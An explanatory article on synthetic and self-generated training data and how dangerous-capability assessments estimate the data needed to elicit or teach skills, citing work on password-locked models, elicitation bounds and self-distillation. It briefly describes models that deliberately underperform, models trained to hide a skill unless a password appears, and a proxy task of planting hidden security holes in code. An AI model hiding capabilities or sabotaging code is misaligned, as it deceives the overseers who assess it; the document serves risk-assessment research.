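# Synthetic and distilled training data and the cost of teaching AI models specialized skills

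## Why risk assessments train models and count the data

Synthetic training data are examples written by an AI model and used to train that model or another. Developers use them because running a model costs much less than paying experts to write examples. This saving also matters for AI safety. To judge how dangerous a model could become in the wrong hands, assessors sometimes train it in a dangerous skill under controlled conditions and record how much data this takes. A large data requirement is a real obstacle to a criminal or terrorist if experts must write the examples, but it may be a much smaller obstacle than it seems if a model can write them.

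### What an assessment measures

A dangerous-capability assessment estimates whether, and how much, a model could help someone cause serious harm. Developers, government bodies and outside auditors carry out these assessments before release. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* specifies four risks for developers of the most advanced models to examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large-scale cyber-attacks; manipulation of large populations or of people in power; and the loss of human control over a model. The chapter is part of a code of practice published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers sign the code voluntarily and can use it to comply with the EU's AI Act.

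*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, divides a risk assessment into four steps. First, assessors choose a measure of risk, such as the number of hidden security holes a model could slip into a company's code each month. Second, they build a proxy task that resembles the real one, such as a set of programming problems in which the model tries to plant such holes under supervision. Third, they do whatever they can to make the model perform well on the proxy task, which is called elicitation. Fourth, they extrapolate from the score to the real setting. The goal is an upper bound, a figure that the model will not exceed in use. Weak elicitation makes that bound unreliable, because somebody else may later try harder.

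The easiest way to elicit a skill is to ask for it in a prompt, the text that a user types in. Prompts can be elaborate, and *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also covers giving the model tools such as a Python interpreter, picking the best of several answers, and having several copies of a model criticise each other. The institute cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. But none of these techniques changes the model itself, and a model may have a skill that it does not show under any prompt the assessors think of.

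One reason to train models during a risk assessment is that developers teach them to refuse dangerous requests. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that abilities developers have tried to remove can return through a cleverly worded prompt or after further training on a small number of new examples. A refusal during testing is therefore weak evidence about what the model would do for someone able to retrain it.

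Retraining changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on demonstrations, each pairing a task with a worked solution, so that it becomes more likely to produce similar solutions. Reinforcement learning scores many of the model's own attempts instead of using worked solutions, and makes attempts like the better-scoring ones more likely.

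Who can do this depends on how the developer releases the model. If the developer publishes the model's weights for download, known as open weights, anyone with suitable hardware can train it and nobody can recall it. With fine-tuning access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers but lets customers send in training data and use the resulting model. Casper and colleagues gave Llama-2 as an example of open weights at the time and GPT-3.5 as an example of fine-tuning access. They also listed leaks as a third route, citing the image generator Stable Diffusion. In all three cases, an assessor who only types prompts is testing something weaker than what an adversary could have.

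### Ten examples or fifty thousand

When assessors fine-tune the target model, the model whose risk they are assessing, and it gains a new ability, the number of demonstrations they used helps show whether the training taught the skill or brought out what was already there. Ten one-page worked solutions are too little to teach a profession, so if they were enough, nearly all of the skill must have been in the weights already. This is an elicited capability, and almost anyone who can fine-tune the model can obtain it. If the same result took fifty thousand demonstrations, the data may well have put the skill there, which makes it a taught capability. Who can obtain a taught capability depends heavily on where the data come from.

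In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested how few demonstrations it takes to elicit a model's hidden skill. In the programming version, they took a seven-billion-parameter model that could write code and trained it to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned the locked model on correct solutions, without using the password, and measured how much of the skill returned. On tasks with long answers, such as programs and mathematical derivations, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the skill. Demonstrations that were often wrong gave worse results, however many were used.

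On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the locked model by contrast needed a few hundred examples, although the skill was just as surely present. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written solution carries more information than the letter of a correct answer and is harder to memorise. A small count is therefore good evidence that the model already had the skill, but a large count could mean either that the model learned the skill from the data or that each example carried little information. The locked models are also an artificial case, because the researchers hid the skill on purpose and knew it was there. In ordinary cases there is no sharp line between skills a model already had and skills it gained from the training, and researchers have begun to look for formal measures of how much the training added.

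Greenblatt and colleagues also had to define what it means for a model to have a capability it does not show. They say a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it could not include a French–English dictionary. Much the same test applies to training data.

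Chess gives a harmless example of both kinds. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, reports on experiments by the blogger Dynomight, who had found that most language models of the time played chess terribly, while one older OpenAI model played rather well. Dynomight then got GPT-4o, a newer chat model, to play almost as well as the older one. One of the two tricks that helped most was to put three examples in the prompt, each showing a list of moves and the kind of reply wanted. The other was to have the model repeat the whole game so far before moving. The weights never changed, and three examples are too few to teach chess, though they can show which notation to use and what sort of answer to give. The prompt elicited a skill that very probably came from the original training, since OpenAI has stated that the data for GPT-4, the predecessor of GPT-4o,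 included games in standard notation, all between players rated 1800 or higher.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *Complete Chess Games Enable LLM Become A Chess Master*. They fine-tuned a small open model of three billion weights on more than 20 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) of chess positions, each paired with the best move. After half a billion tokens, the model gave a legal move in 99 per cent of test positions. After 2.75 billion, it found the best move in 40 per cent. Zhang and colleagues put the model's final strength at 1788 on the Elo scale, which would make it a good club player. They based this figure on 100 games against an engine setting rated between 1570 and 1720, of which the model won 30 and lost 69. The figure looks generous, because by the usual Elo arithmetic that is the score of a player about 140 points weaker than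 the opponent. Even so, the model had learned to play complete games, and most of that ability had to come from the data.

The chess program Stockfish chose those moves, so the researchers needed computing time but paid no expert fees to produce 20 billion tokens of instruction. Anyone who had estimated the cost from a human teacher's hours would have thought the skill far too expensive to teach.

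### Standing in for an adversary

Assessors who fine-tune a model to see how dangerous it can become are standing in for potential adversaries. Redwood Research calls this human-bounding elicitation. A team does its best with the model to set an upper bound on what a human adversary could do with it. (Redwood Research treats models that underperform on purpose as a separate problem, which needs other arguments.) The bound holds only if the team is at least as capable as the people it represents. Redwood Research gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors, which has more people than the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and probably more skill per person. The whole open-source community is far more capable than such a team, but the team can read whatever that community publishes as well as the terrorists can, so it keeps its lead over them.

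The argument assumes that the model and its surroundings stay as they are. A developer can repeat the assessment when better methods appear and, if it has kept the weights secure, respond to the result. It cannot withdraw a model whose weights it has published. Redwood Research also doubts that any team could match everything the world's researchers may later invent. Those inventions could include cheaper ways to produce training data, so a ceiling based on the cost of expert-written data assumes that the cost will stay high.

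The European code contains a similar rule. Its signatories are to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, including methods such as fine-tuning, and to match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to the scenario. The code suggests that evaluators have a relevant doctorate or three years of work in the field, and it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The AI Security Institute also uses its experiments to represent different kinds of malicious actor, who vary in technical ability, subject knowledge and computing power.

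Training data are harder to put on such a list. The code's provisions on elicitation and on evaluators' resources set no amount, so assessors have to set a data budget, the amount of data they think the adversary could get. If the budget is too low, the adversary could exceed the ceiling the assessment finds, but an absurdly high budget makes every model look dangerous, because enough good data will teach a model many things.

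### What experts charge

Assessors have good reasons to measure data in expert-written demonstrations rather than in tokens, files or dollars of computing. Supervised fine-tuning generally needs demonstrations made by people, as Redwood Research notes, and these are expensive. An adversary can rent computing power and download training software, but he usually lacks expertise, which is why the model would be useful to him. The number of demonstrations an expert would have to write is therefore a fair measure of how far the adversary is from his goal, as long as only human experts can write them.

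One commercial project gives an idea of what expert training data costs. El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload*, reported that OpenAI had brought in more than 100 former investment bankers to help train its models in financial modelling. According to a person familiar with the project, they received $150 an hour to write prompts and build spreadsheet models, and each was expected to submit about one model a week. The hourly rate leaves out the cost of screening and review. Applicants had to pass an interview with a chatbot, a test on financial statements and a modelling exercise, and a reviewer sent work back for correction before OpenAI used it.

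Other fields pay less. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train AI models, claims to pay an average of $86 an hour and a total of about $2 million a day, according to Fortune (2026). Its advertised rates ran from $10 for bilingual speakers to $150 for finance experts. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that Mercor pays around 30,000 people, including lawyers, doctors and osteopaths. At the average rate, $2 million buys about 23,000 hours of work a day, less than an hour per person, so for most of them it can only be a side job.

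Suppose one demonstration takes an expert four hours at $150 an hour. Ten demonstrations then cost $6,000, which one determined person could raise. Fifty thousand cost $30 million and take 200,000 hours, roughly a year's full-time work for a hundred people. Only a state or a large company could organise that, and it could hardly do so in secret. These prices also assume the work is lawful. Someone recruiting experts to write demonstrations of a weapons-related skill would have to find willing ones, and some of those approached might go to the police.

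The calculation assumes that an expert writes every demonstration, but there are three other ways to get them. The target model can write its own training data, called self-generated data. A stronger model can write the data, and training on them is called distillation, with the stronger model as teacher and the target model as student. Somebody can also have a model produce many attempts and keep only those that pass a checker, which can be a program, another model, a person or an experiment that decides whether an output is correct. People often combine this filter with one of the other two methods. Greenblatt and colleagues took their programming and mathematics demonstrations from GPT-4, so no human expert wrote even the single example that unlocked a model's skill.

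Assessors therefore have to decide how to count generated data. OpenAI faced a version of this problem in 2025, when it fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models to estimate the worst that others could do with them. If assessors don't count generated data at all, a limit of ten expert demonstrations may allow ten training examples or a million, depending on what a model can make from the ten. If they count every generated example as though an expert had written it, they may estimate that something an adversary could produce over a weekend would cost millions of dollars. Which approach is closer to the truth depends on how much a model can learn from data that no expert wrote, and on how much work is left for the expert when a machine writes the examples.

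## What an expert demonstration adds to a model

An expert who writes a demonstration chooses a task, works out a solution and checks that it is right. She may also use facts that were not in the model's training data. Her fee covers all of this work, so finding out how much of it a machine could take over requires looking at each part separately.

### The parts of a demonstration

Suppose a frozen-food warehouse wants a program that reads a day's temperature records and prints the average for each hour of the clock. The sensor numbers the hours from 0 to 23, starting at six in the morning, when the first shift arrives. A programmer who works there writes the request and a ten-line solution that shifts every hour number by six. She runs it on last Tuesday's file and compares the averages with the log sheet.

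The expert's demonstration contains four things: the task, a candidate solution, the judgement that the solution is correct, and a fact the model lacks, the six o'clock start. The judgement is easy to overlook because it isn't written down. She conveys it by handing over this program instead of one of the faulty drafts that came before it.

Any model that writes code can generate more tasks, such as finding the coldest hour or counting the minutes spent above minus 18 degrees, and write candidate solutions for each. Most of these programs will wrongly assume that the count starts at midnight. They will run without an error message and print plausible averages, each placed six hours from its correct time. Someone who sees only the model's output cannot tell these programs from correct ones.

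A checker can supply the judgement. In the warehouse, this could be a short test that runs each program on Tuesday's file and compares the result with the log sheet. If the model writes a few thousand programs and a handful happen to shift the hours by six, only those pass. A training set made from them contains the six o'clock start, although nobody wrote it into a demonstration. That fact came from the log sheet, which somebody at the warehouse had to copy into the test. A simpler test that only confirmed that the program runs would let all the midnight versions through.

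A stronger model used as a teacher makes fewer mistakes than the target model, though its solutions can still be wrong. It can also pass on facts from its own training data, such as the commands of a programming library released after the target model's training ended. But it can't supply facts about how the warehouse's sensor behaves unless the warehouse has published them.

| Source of the data | Tasks | Candidate solutions | Judgement | Missing facts |
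|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model alone | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Target model with a checker | Yes | Yes | As far as the checker tests | Only those built into the checker |
| Stronger model | Yes | Yes | As far as the teacher is reliable | Only those the teacher has |

How much each part of a demonstration adds depends on what the model could do beforehand. The password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues could already program, so a demonstration added little beyond the judgement, which indicated that the researchers wanted good programs rather than bad ones.

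### Measuring a demonstration in bits

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much a model learns from its training data. The method uses the probability that a language model assigns to each possible answer. If the model assigns probability p to the right answer, it takes −log₂ p bits to communicate that answer to somebody who has the same model. That is one bit when p is one half, three bits when p is one eighth, and almost none when p is close to one.

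Now imagine two people, Alice and Bob, with identical copies of a model. Both have a list of tasks, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the answer to the first task, using a code based on the model's own probabilities. Both of them train their copies on that answer in exactly the same way, and then she sends the next one. The copies stay identical throughout, so Bob ends up with the trained model although Alice never sent him a single weight. The number of bits she sent is the prequential description length, a term that combines "predictive" and "sequential":

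MDL = −log₂ p₀(y₁|x₁) − log₂ p₁(y₂|x₂) − … − log₂ pₙ₋₁(yₙ|xₙ)

In this formula, x₁ is the first task, y₁ is its answer, and p₁ is the model after training on one example. MDL stands for minimum description length.

Some of those bits had no lasting effect, because even the finished model cannot predict every new answer with certainty. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract what the same number of new answers would still cost after training. The result is the excess description length:

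EDL = MDL − n × L

Here n is the number of examples and L is the average number of bits the finished model needs to encode an answer to a new task from the same source. Suppose Alice needs 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits to send four answers, and the finished model still needs 1 bit for each new answer. She sent 7 bits and four new answers would take 4, so the model has absorbed the excess of 3 bits. If the answers are random, the model can memorise them but cannot use them to predict new ones, and the excess is zero on average.

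Bob has the tasks from the beginning, so the measure includes only what the answers contribute and excludes any value an expert adds by choosing good tasks.

### A toy model of teaching

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified models to show how elicitation and teaching differ on this measure. They base their model of teaching on the coupon collector problem, in which a collector buys random coupons until the set is complete. In their version, an AI model has to learn K commands of an unfamiliar programming language. Each training example uses one command, drawn at random, and the model learns that command from a single example. An answer that uses an unknown command takes D more bits to encode than one that uses a known command.

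After n examples the model has met about K(1 − e^(−n/K)) different commands. Each first meeting cost D extra bits, so Alice has sent D × K(1 − e^(−n/K)) bits on top of the basic cost of the answers. A share e^(−n/K) of the commands is still unknown at that point, which means that n new answers would cost n × D × e^(−n/K) extra bits. The basic cost is the same on both sides and cancels out, leaving

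EDL ≈ D × [K(1 − e^(−n/K)) − n e^(−n/K)]

With 100 commands and one extra bit for each unknown one, 10 examples give an excess of only half a bit, or 0.05 bits per example. Alice has used about ten extra bits by then, but ten new answers would need nearly as many, since most of them would use commands that have not yet appeared. After 100 examples the excess is 26 bits, or 0.26 per example. The excess per example peaks at 0.30 bits after about 179 examples, when 83 of the 100 commands have appeared, and then falls because more and more examples repeat earlier commands. By 1,000 examples the total excess has levelled off at almost 100 bits, or 0.10 per example.

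Elicitation gives a different curve. Suppose the target model can already write the warehouse program for any starting hour and assigns equal probability to all 24. The first demonstration identifies the right hour, which takes log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. Later demonstrations add nothing to that total, so the average per example drops to 2.3 bits with the second demonstration and keeps falling. Donoway and colleagues treat a steady fall in this average as the mark of elicitation and an initial rise as the mark of teaching.

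By this standard the six o'clock start counts as elicited, even though the fact was new to the model. This is sensible for estimating data needs, because a missing fact with only 24 possible values takes little data to teach. A forty-character access code would take much more, because the model would have to learn it character by character.

The measure could mislead an assessor in two ways. First, early demonstrations often teach the model how to lay out its answers, which can make the curve fall at first even when the skill is absent. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the text that contains the answer. Second, the measure averages over all tasks. If a rule applies to one task in 200 and saves 8 bits there, it raises the average improvement by only 0.04 bits per example. In a dangerous project, a detail that rare might still decide whether the attempt works.

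### Tests on real models

The toy models are deliberately crude, so Donoway and colleagues use separate experiments to show that real models behave similarly. They summarise results for Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters (weights), in which elicitation produced the steady fall and teaching produced the initial rise. In the most persuasive experiment, researchers first taught a model the underlying skill, such as multiplication in operator notation. A task that had looked like teaching then looked like elicitation and needed 10 to 100 times less information.

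*Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, applies the same measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance. Teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more bits.

However, better prediction does not always mean better performance. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, researchers fine-tuned three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The version with 32 billion parameters recovered much of the reasoning performance. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting solutions held back from training. Since excess description length depends only on prediction,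 it could indicate progress in the small models that their test scores did not show. The experiment also limits what we can conclude when a model learns from only a few examples, because the same 29 solutions were enough for the largest model but did little or no good for the smaller two.

Donoway and colleagues did not test the measure on self-generated data, but its definition implies that the excess should be about zero when the target model writes the answers by ordinary sampling, or negative if training damages the model. The target model's own probabilities produced the answers, so no other model, including the trained version, can encode them in fewer bits on average.

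The prediction changes if somebody keeps only the model's most likely answer to each task. An answer with a probability of 60 per cent takes 0.74 bits to encode at first, and almost none once the model has learned to give that answer every time. The excess is then positive, although no expert, teacher or checker contributed anything. The answer may also be wrong, because training and test answers come from the same source by definition, and a model that learns to start every count at midnight can score as well as one that learns to start at six. A positive excess is evidence that the model's predictions have changed, but an assessor needs other evidence to show that they are correct or that the information came from outside.

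### Training a hundred parameters

Another approach is to limit how much of the model the training can change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper, researchers trained only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. They compared the result with the original model and with a fully fine-tuned version. If the original scores 20 per cent on a test, the fully fine-tuned version 60 and the partly trained one 40, the partial training has recovered half of the performance gap.

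Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50 per cent of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent. At 32 bits each, a hundred parameters can hold at most 3,200 bits, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text, which is too little for a course in mathematics. When training so few parameters produces a large gain, most of the skill must already be in the parameters the researchers didn't train.

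A logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, fits the relation between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. One such curve has the form

share recovered = 1 / (1 + (N₀/N)^k)

where N is the number of trained parameters, N₀ is the number that recovers half of the gap, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose 100 parameters recover half and 10,000 recover 95 per cent. This curve then gives about 19 per cent at 10 parameters and 81 per cent at 1,000, so each tenfold increase in the middle brings a large gain and the last few per cent are the most expensive. The researchers found that the relation held across task formats, subject areas, model families and sizes, including models trained to reason at length.

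Independent work suggests that randomly choosing which parameters to train does little harm to performance. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* compares random selection with LoRA, the most popular method of training a model cheaply, which freezes the existing parameters and adds a small set of new ones. The two performed about equally well with similar numbers of trainable parameters.

The parameter counts are upper bounds on the minimum, since a better choice of which parameters to train might require fewer. They are also a poor substitute for a count of training examples, because a developer might tune a hundred parameters with ten demonstrations or with ten thousand. An adversary who has the weights can train as many parameters as the hardware allows. The method can show how accessible a skill was before training, but not how much expert work it takes to bring the skill out. The researchers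 describe it only as a potential way to tell elicitation from teaching.

The same procedure would work on self-generated data. If training a hundred parameters on the target model's own programs closed half of the gap to full fine-tuning on expert-written programs, the model very probably had the skill already. A poor result could mean either that the model lacked the skill or that its programs contained too many errors. The fully fine-tuned version would still need to train on expert-written data, because if it trained on self-generated programs and gained nothing from them, there would be no gap to close. The paper's abstract mentions no trial with self-generated data.

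### Reweighting and reaching further

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) compare what a model can produce before and after training. They distinguish elicitation, where training only makes some existing behaviours more frequent, from creation, where it brings new behaviours within the model's reach. Their framework borrows the idea of free energy from physics, where a system settles into a balance between low energy and disorder.

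In the version for reinforcement learning, training seeks a high average reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the original model. A number β sets the size of the penalty. The best compromise has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose one in a thousand of the target model's programs for the warehouse shifts the hours by six, and the trainers give a reward of 1 to programs that pass the test and 0 to all others. With β at 1, the share of correct programs rises from 0.1 to about 0.27 per cent. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a correct program by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the share rises to 96 per cent. The original model could have written every one of those programs, though someone who saw only the test scores would think it had learned something new. If its probability of writing a correct program had been exactly zero,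 no reward could have raised it.

Supervised fine-tuning fits the same scheme. It multiplies the old probability of each answer by the ratio of the answer's frequency in the demonstrations to its frequency in the model's earlier output. The formula fails if the demonstrations contain an answer the model could never give, because the ratio is then infinite. Li and Liu treat this case as the formal boundary between elicitation and creation.

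Language models give almost every string of text some tiny probability, so a test for zero probability would be useless. Li and Liu therefore define a model's accessible support as the behaviours it can produce within a limited budget for sampling, search and training. A program that comes up once in a thousand attempts has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in ten attempts and a 95 per cent chance in 3,000. They call this part of the distribution the tail, where behaviours are rare but can be found with enough sampling.

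Long tasks can lie behind what Li and Liu call a barrier. If a program needs ten unusual steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten, a complete solution appears once in ten billion attempts. Testing after every step lets a developer keep each correct step and continue from there, which takes about a hundred attempts in all. Li and Liu would count this gain as creation, since the step-by-step search made available a solution that ordinary sampling would almost never have found. Behaviours that need new information, such as the forty-character access code, lie beyond the barriers.

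This division cuts across the familiar one between supervised fine-tuning, often described as imitation, and reinforcement learning, often described as discovery. Supervised fine-tuning can expand what a model can reach if the demonstrations come from an expert, a stronger model or a long search, while reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for changing the model may only make rare successes common. Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can help create capabilities, especially in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is often easier than writing one, but they credit such cases to combining rewards with search, tools or outside feedback. A fair comparison would give supervised fine-tuning the same checked solutions that reinforcement learning uses.

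Li and Liu's position paper contains no experiments, and they concede that there is no single way to estimate accessible support, which depends on both the model and the budget. That dependence is useful in a risk assessment, provided the assessors fix the budget in advance. An adversary with a rented computing cluster may be able to elicit a skill that a hobbyist would have to teach the model from scratch.

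If a model writes the demonstrations by ordinary sampling, each answer appears in them about as often as the model would already give it. The ratio is then about one for every answer, so the framework predicts that training on them will change nothing. A checker that removes failed answers makes successful ones more frequent, but it adds no new successes unless it is combined with search, tools or outside information. Li and Liu discuss data selected by a checker but did not test it or any other kind of self-generated data.

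The ratio stays at one only if the model writes the data under the conditions in which people later use the model. A developer can put worked examples or long instructions in the prompt when generating the data, then leave them out during training. The answers then come from a different distribution than the model would produce without that help, and training on them can change its behaviour even if nobody checks any of them.

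## Training a model on its own outputs without checking them

The simplest way to produce training data without an expert is to collect a model's ordinary answers to some tasks and train the same model on them. As Li and Liu's framework predicts, the first training step then changes nothing on average. A team at Apple, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, give a short proof. Training on an answer y to a task x moves the weights along the gradient ∇ log p(y|x), the direction that raises the answer's log-probability fastest. If the model itself supplies the answers, the average direction is

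E[∇ log p(y|x)] = Σ p(y|x) × ∇p(y|x) / p(y|x) = Σ ∇p(y|x)

= ∇ Σ p(y|x) = ∇ 1 = 0

The sums run over all possible answers. The first line uses the rule for differentiating a logarithm, and the second uses the fact that probabilities add up to one whatever the weights are.

Suppose the model for the frozen-food warehouse starts the count at six in one program out of a thousand and at midnight in the other 999. On the log-odds scale, training on the rare program pushes the model towards six by 0.999, and each midnight program pushes it back by 0.001. The 999 small pushes cancel the large one exactly. The pushes also cancel when most of the programs are correct, so a model that is right nine times in ten stays at that rate.

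The proof covers only the average. In a real training set, the rare program may appear twice or not at all, so the weights still move a little at random. If the training set stays fixed, the original model remains the best fit to the distribution the set was drawn from, and over a long run the model being trained will mostly memorise chance features of the sample.

The proof also assumes that the answers come from the model's full distribution, and that the model is trained on them with the same prompt it saw when it wrote them. A developer who breaks either condition can get useful training data without checking whether any answer is right.

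### Sampling at a different temperature

A language model writes one token at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one. A setting called temperature, T, changes these probabilities before the draw by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to one. If three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78, 20 and 2, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 47, 33 and 19. Developers can also limit the draw to the most likely tokens. Training the model on the resulting samples shifts its probabilities towards the altered ones.

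A low temperature helps when the model's most likely token is usually right, because the model then picks wrong tokens less often. Zhang and colleagues sampled only one of their six models, Llama-3.1-8B, below a temperature of 1. They used a temperature of 0.8, with truncation, to generate one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. They removed empty answers and one-line stubs but did not test the programs. After training on the rest, the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of 131 competitive programming problems, rose from 12.7 to 16.2 per cent.

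The other five models sampled at temperatures above 1. The largest gain was for Qwen3-30B-Instruct, which rose from 42.4 to 55.3 per cent with a temperature of 1.6, again with truncation. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", such as the name of a variable already in use, only one token is right. At a "fork", such as the first line of a function, several tokens lead to different workable solutions. Truncation removes the wrong tokens at a lock but leaves several good ones at a fork, where the high temperature makes their probabilities more equal. The trained model can then try different approaches with fewer errors in the code. Changing the temperature of the original model could not achieve both at once, and its best score at any setting was 43.5 per cent.

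In a deliberately absurd version, the researchers set the temperature to 2 and switched truncation off. About 62 per cent of the model's answers contained no usable code, and many drifted into nonsense in several languages. Training on them still raised the score to 48.1 per cent. That was the best result from many combinations of training length and temperature, so it overstates the typical gain, but neighbouring combinations scored within a point or two of it. The training elicited a skill the model already had, since it can hardly have learned to program from data that were mostly useless as programs.

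The test had 131 problems, so the gain of 12.9 points amounts to about 17 problems, and the smallest gain among the six models, 2.1 points, amounts to fewer than three. A larger set of 374 problems confirmed the main result, as the score rose from 45.8 to 54.3 per cent. The two largest Qwen models kept their other skills, but a four-billion-parameter model's score on a test of writing shell commands fell from 47.5 to 31.7 per cent.

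### Letting the model choose

A developer can also have the model write many complete answers and train it on the ones the model rates highest, instead of changing individual tokens. Huang, Block and colleagues call this sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024). They accept that a model cannot create information by training on its own output. They explain the gains by proposing that a good answer may already be in the model but take a lot of computing to find, and that training stores the result of the search in the weights.

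Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, can miss the most likely complete answer. Suppose a model begins 60 per cent of its solutions to a geometry problem with algebra and 40 per cent with a diagram. The algebra solutions are split evenly among ten versions, so each makes up 6 per cent of the total. Nine-tenths of the diagram solutions are identical, so that single solution makes up 36 per cent. Greedy decoding misses it because it begins with algebra.

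Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question, kept the one to which the original model assigned the highest probability, and fine-tuned the model on the answers they kept. For Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, accuracy on the difficult mathematics questions in the MATH set rose by 19 per cent relative to greedy decoding. The gain on primary-school arithmetic was only 2 per cent. A typical attempt would probably do worse, because the researchers picked combinations of model and task that looked promising beforehand and reported the best version saved during each training run.

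Sharpening also works only if the good answer appears among the samples. In the theory of Huang and colleagues, the number of samples the fine-tuning method needs grows with 1/p, where p is the probability that the model produces the desired answer. An answer's probability can also be a poor guide to its quality. In a weak model, it may have little to do with correctness. Selecting by probability also favours short answers, because each additional token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below one. On some tasks, this led the method to pick answers that skipped the working, and accuracy fell.

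Majority voting avoids the problem of length by comparing only the final answers. The model solves a problem many times, and the developer keeps the solutions that end in the most common answer. Several correct methods often lead to the right answer, while mistakes tend to produce different wrong ones. If a model gets a problem right in 40 per cent of its attempts and spreads the rest evenly over twelve wrong answers, then in 50 attempts the right answer gets about 20 votes and each wrong one gets two or three. Training on the solutions with the most common answer could then raise the model's accuracy on that problem from 40 per cent to nearly 100.

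Huang and colleagues found that voting over repeated answers, without any training, beat greedy decoding for a range of models and tasks, generally by a wider margin than choosing the likeliest answer did. But voting makes results worse if one mistake is more common than the right answer. If a model is right 40 per cent of the time and makes the same error 50 per cent of the time, the vote will usually pick the error, and training will then reinforce it. The warehouse programs are an extreme case, since 999 out of 1,000 agree on midnight. Voting also needs short answers that a computer can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it does not work directly for an essay or a laboratory plan.

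Another option is to have the model check its own solutions. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models improved in mathematics, science and programming after training on solutions that had passed their own multi-stage review. It also warns that such training can reinforce systematic mistakes and make a model more confident in flawed reasoning. Both methods filter solutions using what the model has already learned, so neither can correct an error that the model makes consistently.

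### Taking the prompt away

The zero-gradient result also does not apply when a model generates answers using a long prompt with extra text c and is then trained on those answers without c. The answers come from p(y|x, c), but training changes p(y|x), so the model learns to behave as though c were still in the prompt.

Somebody at the warehouse could paste the sensor's manual into the prompt and ask the model for 500 programs. Most of them would start the count at six. After training on them, the model would start the count at six without the manual. The same method works with tools. A model can calculate results with a Python interpreter and then learn to give them without it. In both cases the useful information comes from outside the model, even though nobody checks the answers.

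*Self-Instruct* (2022) is an early example. At the time, a plain language model could continue a text but was bad at following instructions. The method gave such a model examples of tasks with solutions, had it write many more, filtered the results and fine-tuned the model on them so that it would follow instructions without being shown examples. People supplied only the initial examples, or seed demonstrations, of which there were 175, according to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023).

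*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to new facts. The model read a passage, listed several implications of it and trained on the list. It then answered questions about the passage without seeing it. Accuracy rose from 33.5 to 47.0 per cent, and the model's own lists worked better than lists by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

However, this was not entirely unchecked. The researchers had first trained the model to write useful lists by rewarding those that led to correct answers, which required knowing the correct answers. In a second experiment, a one-billion-parameter Llama model had to solve visual puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning, after seeing a few solved examples. It could choose ways to multiply the examples, such as rotating or reflecting them, and then train on the results. Without reward training, its choices led to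 a correct solution in 20 per cent of attempts, compared with none when it only had the examples in its prompt. With reward training, the figure was 72.5 per cent. There were only 40 attempts, on eight puzzles that the researchers knew to be solvable, but most of the improvement clearly depended on the outside check.

### Rewriting documents

The prompt method can be extended to a whole collection of texts. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) used 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens, and 4,609 multiple-choice questions about them. The eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 answered 39.5 per cent of the questions correctly without access to the texts, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Training it on the texts lowered its score. One likely reason is that each fact appeared in too few forms. Language models that learn "A is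 B" often fail to learn that B is A, and may need to see a fact hundreds or thousands of times in different wordings to learn it.

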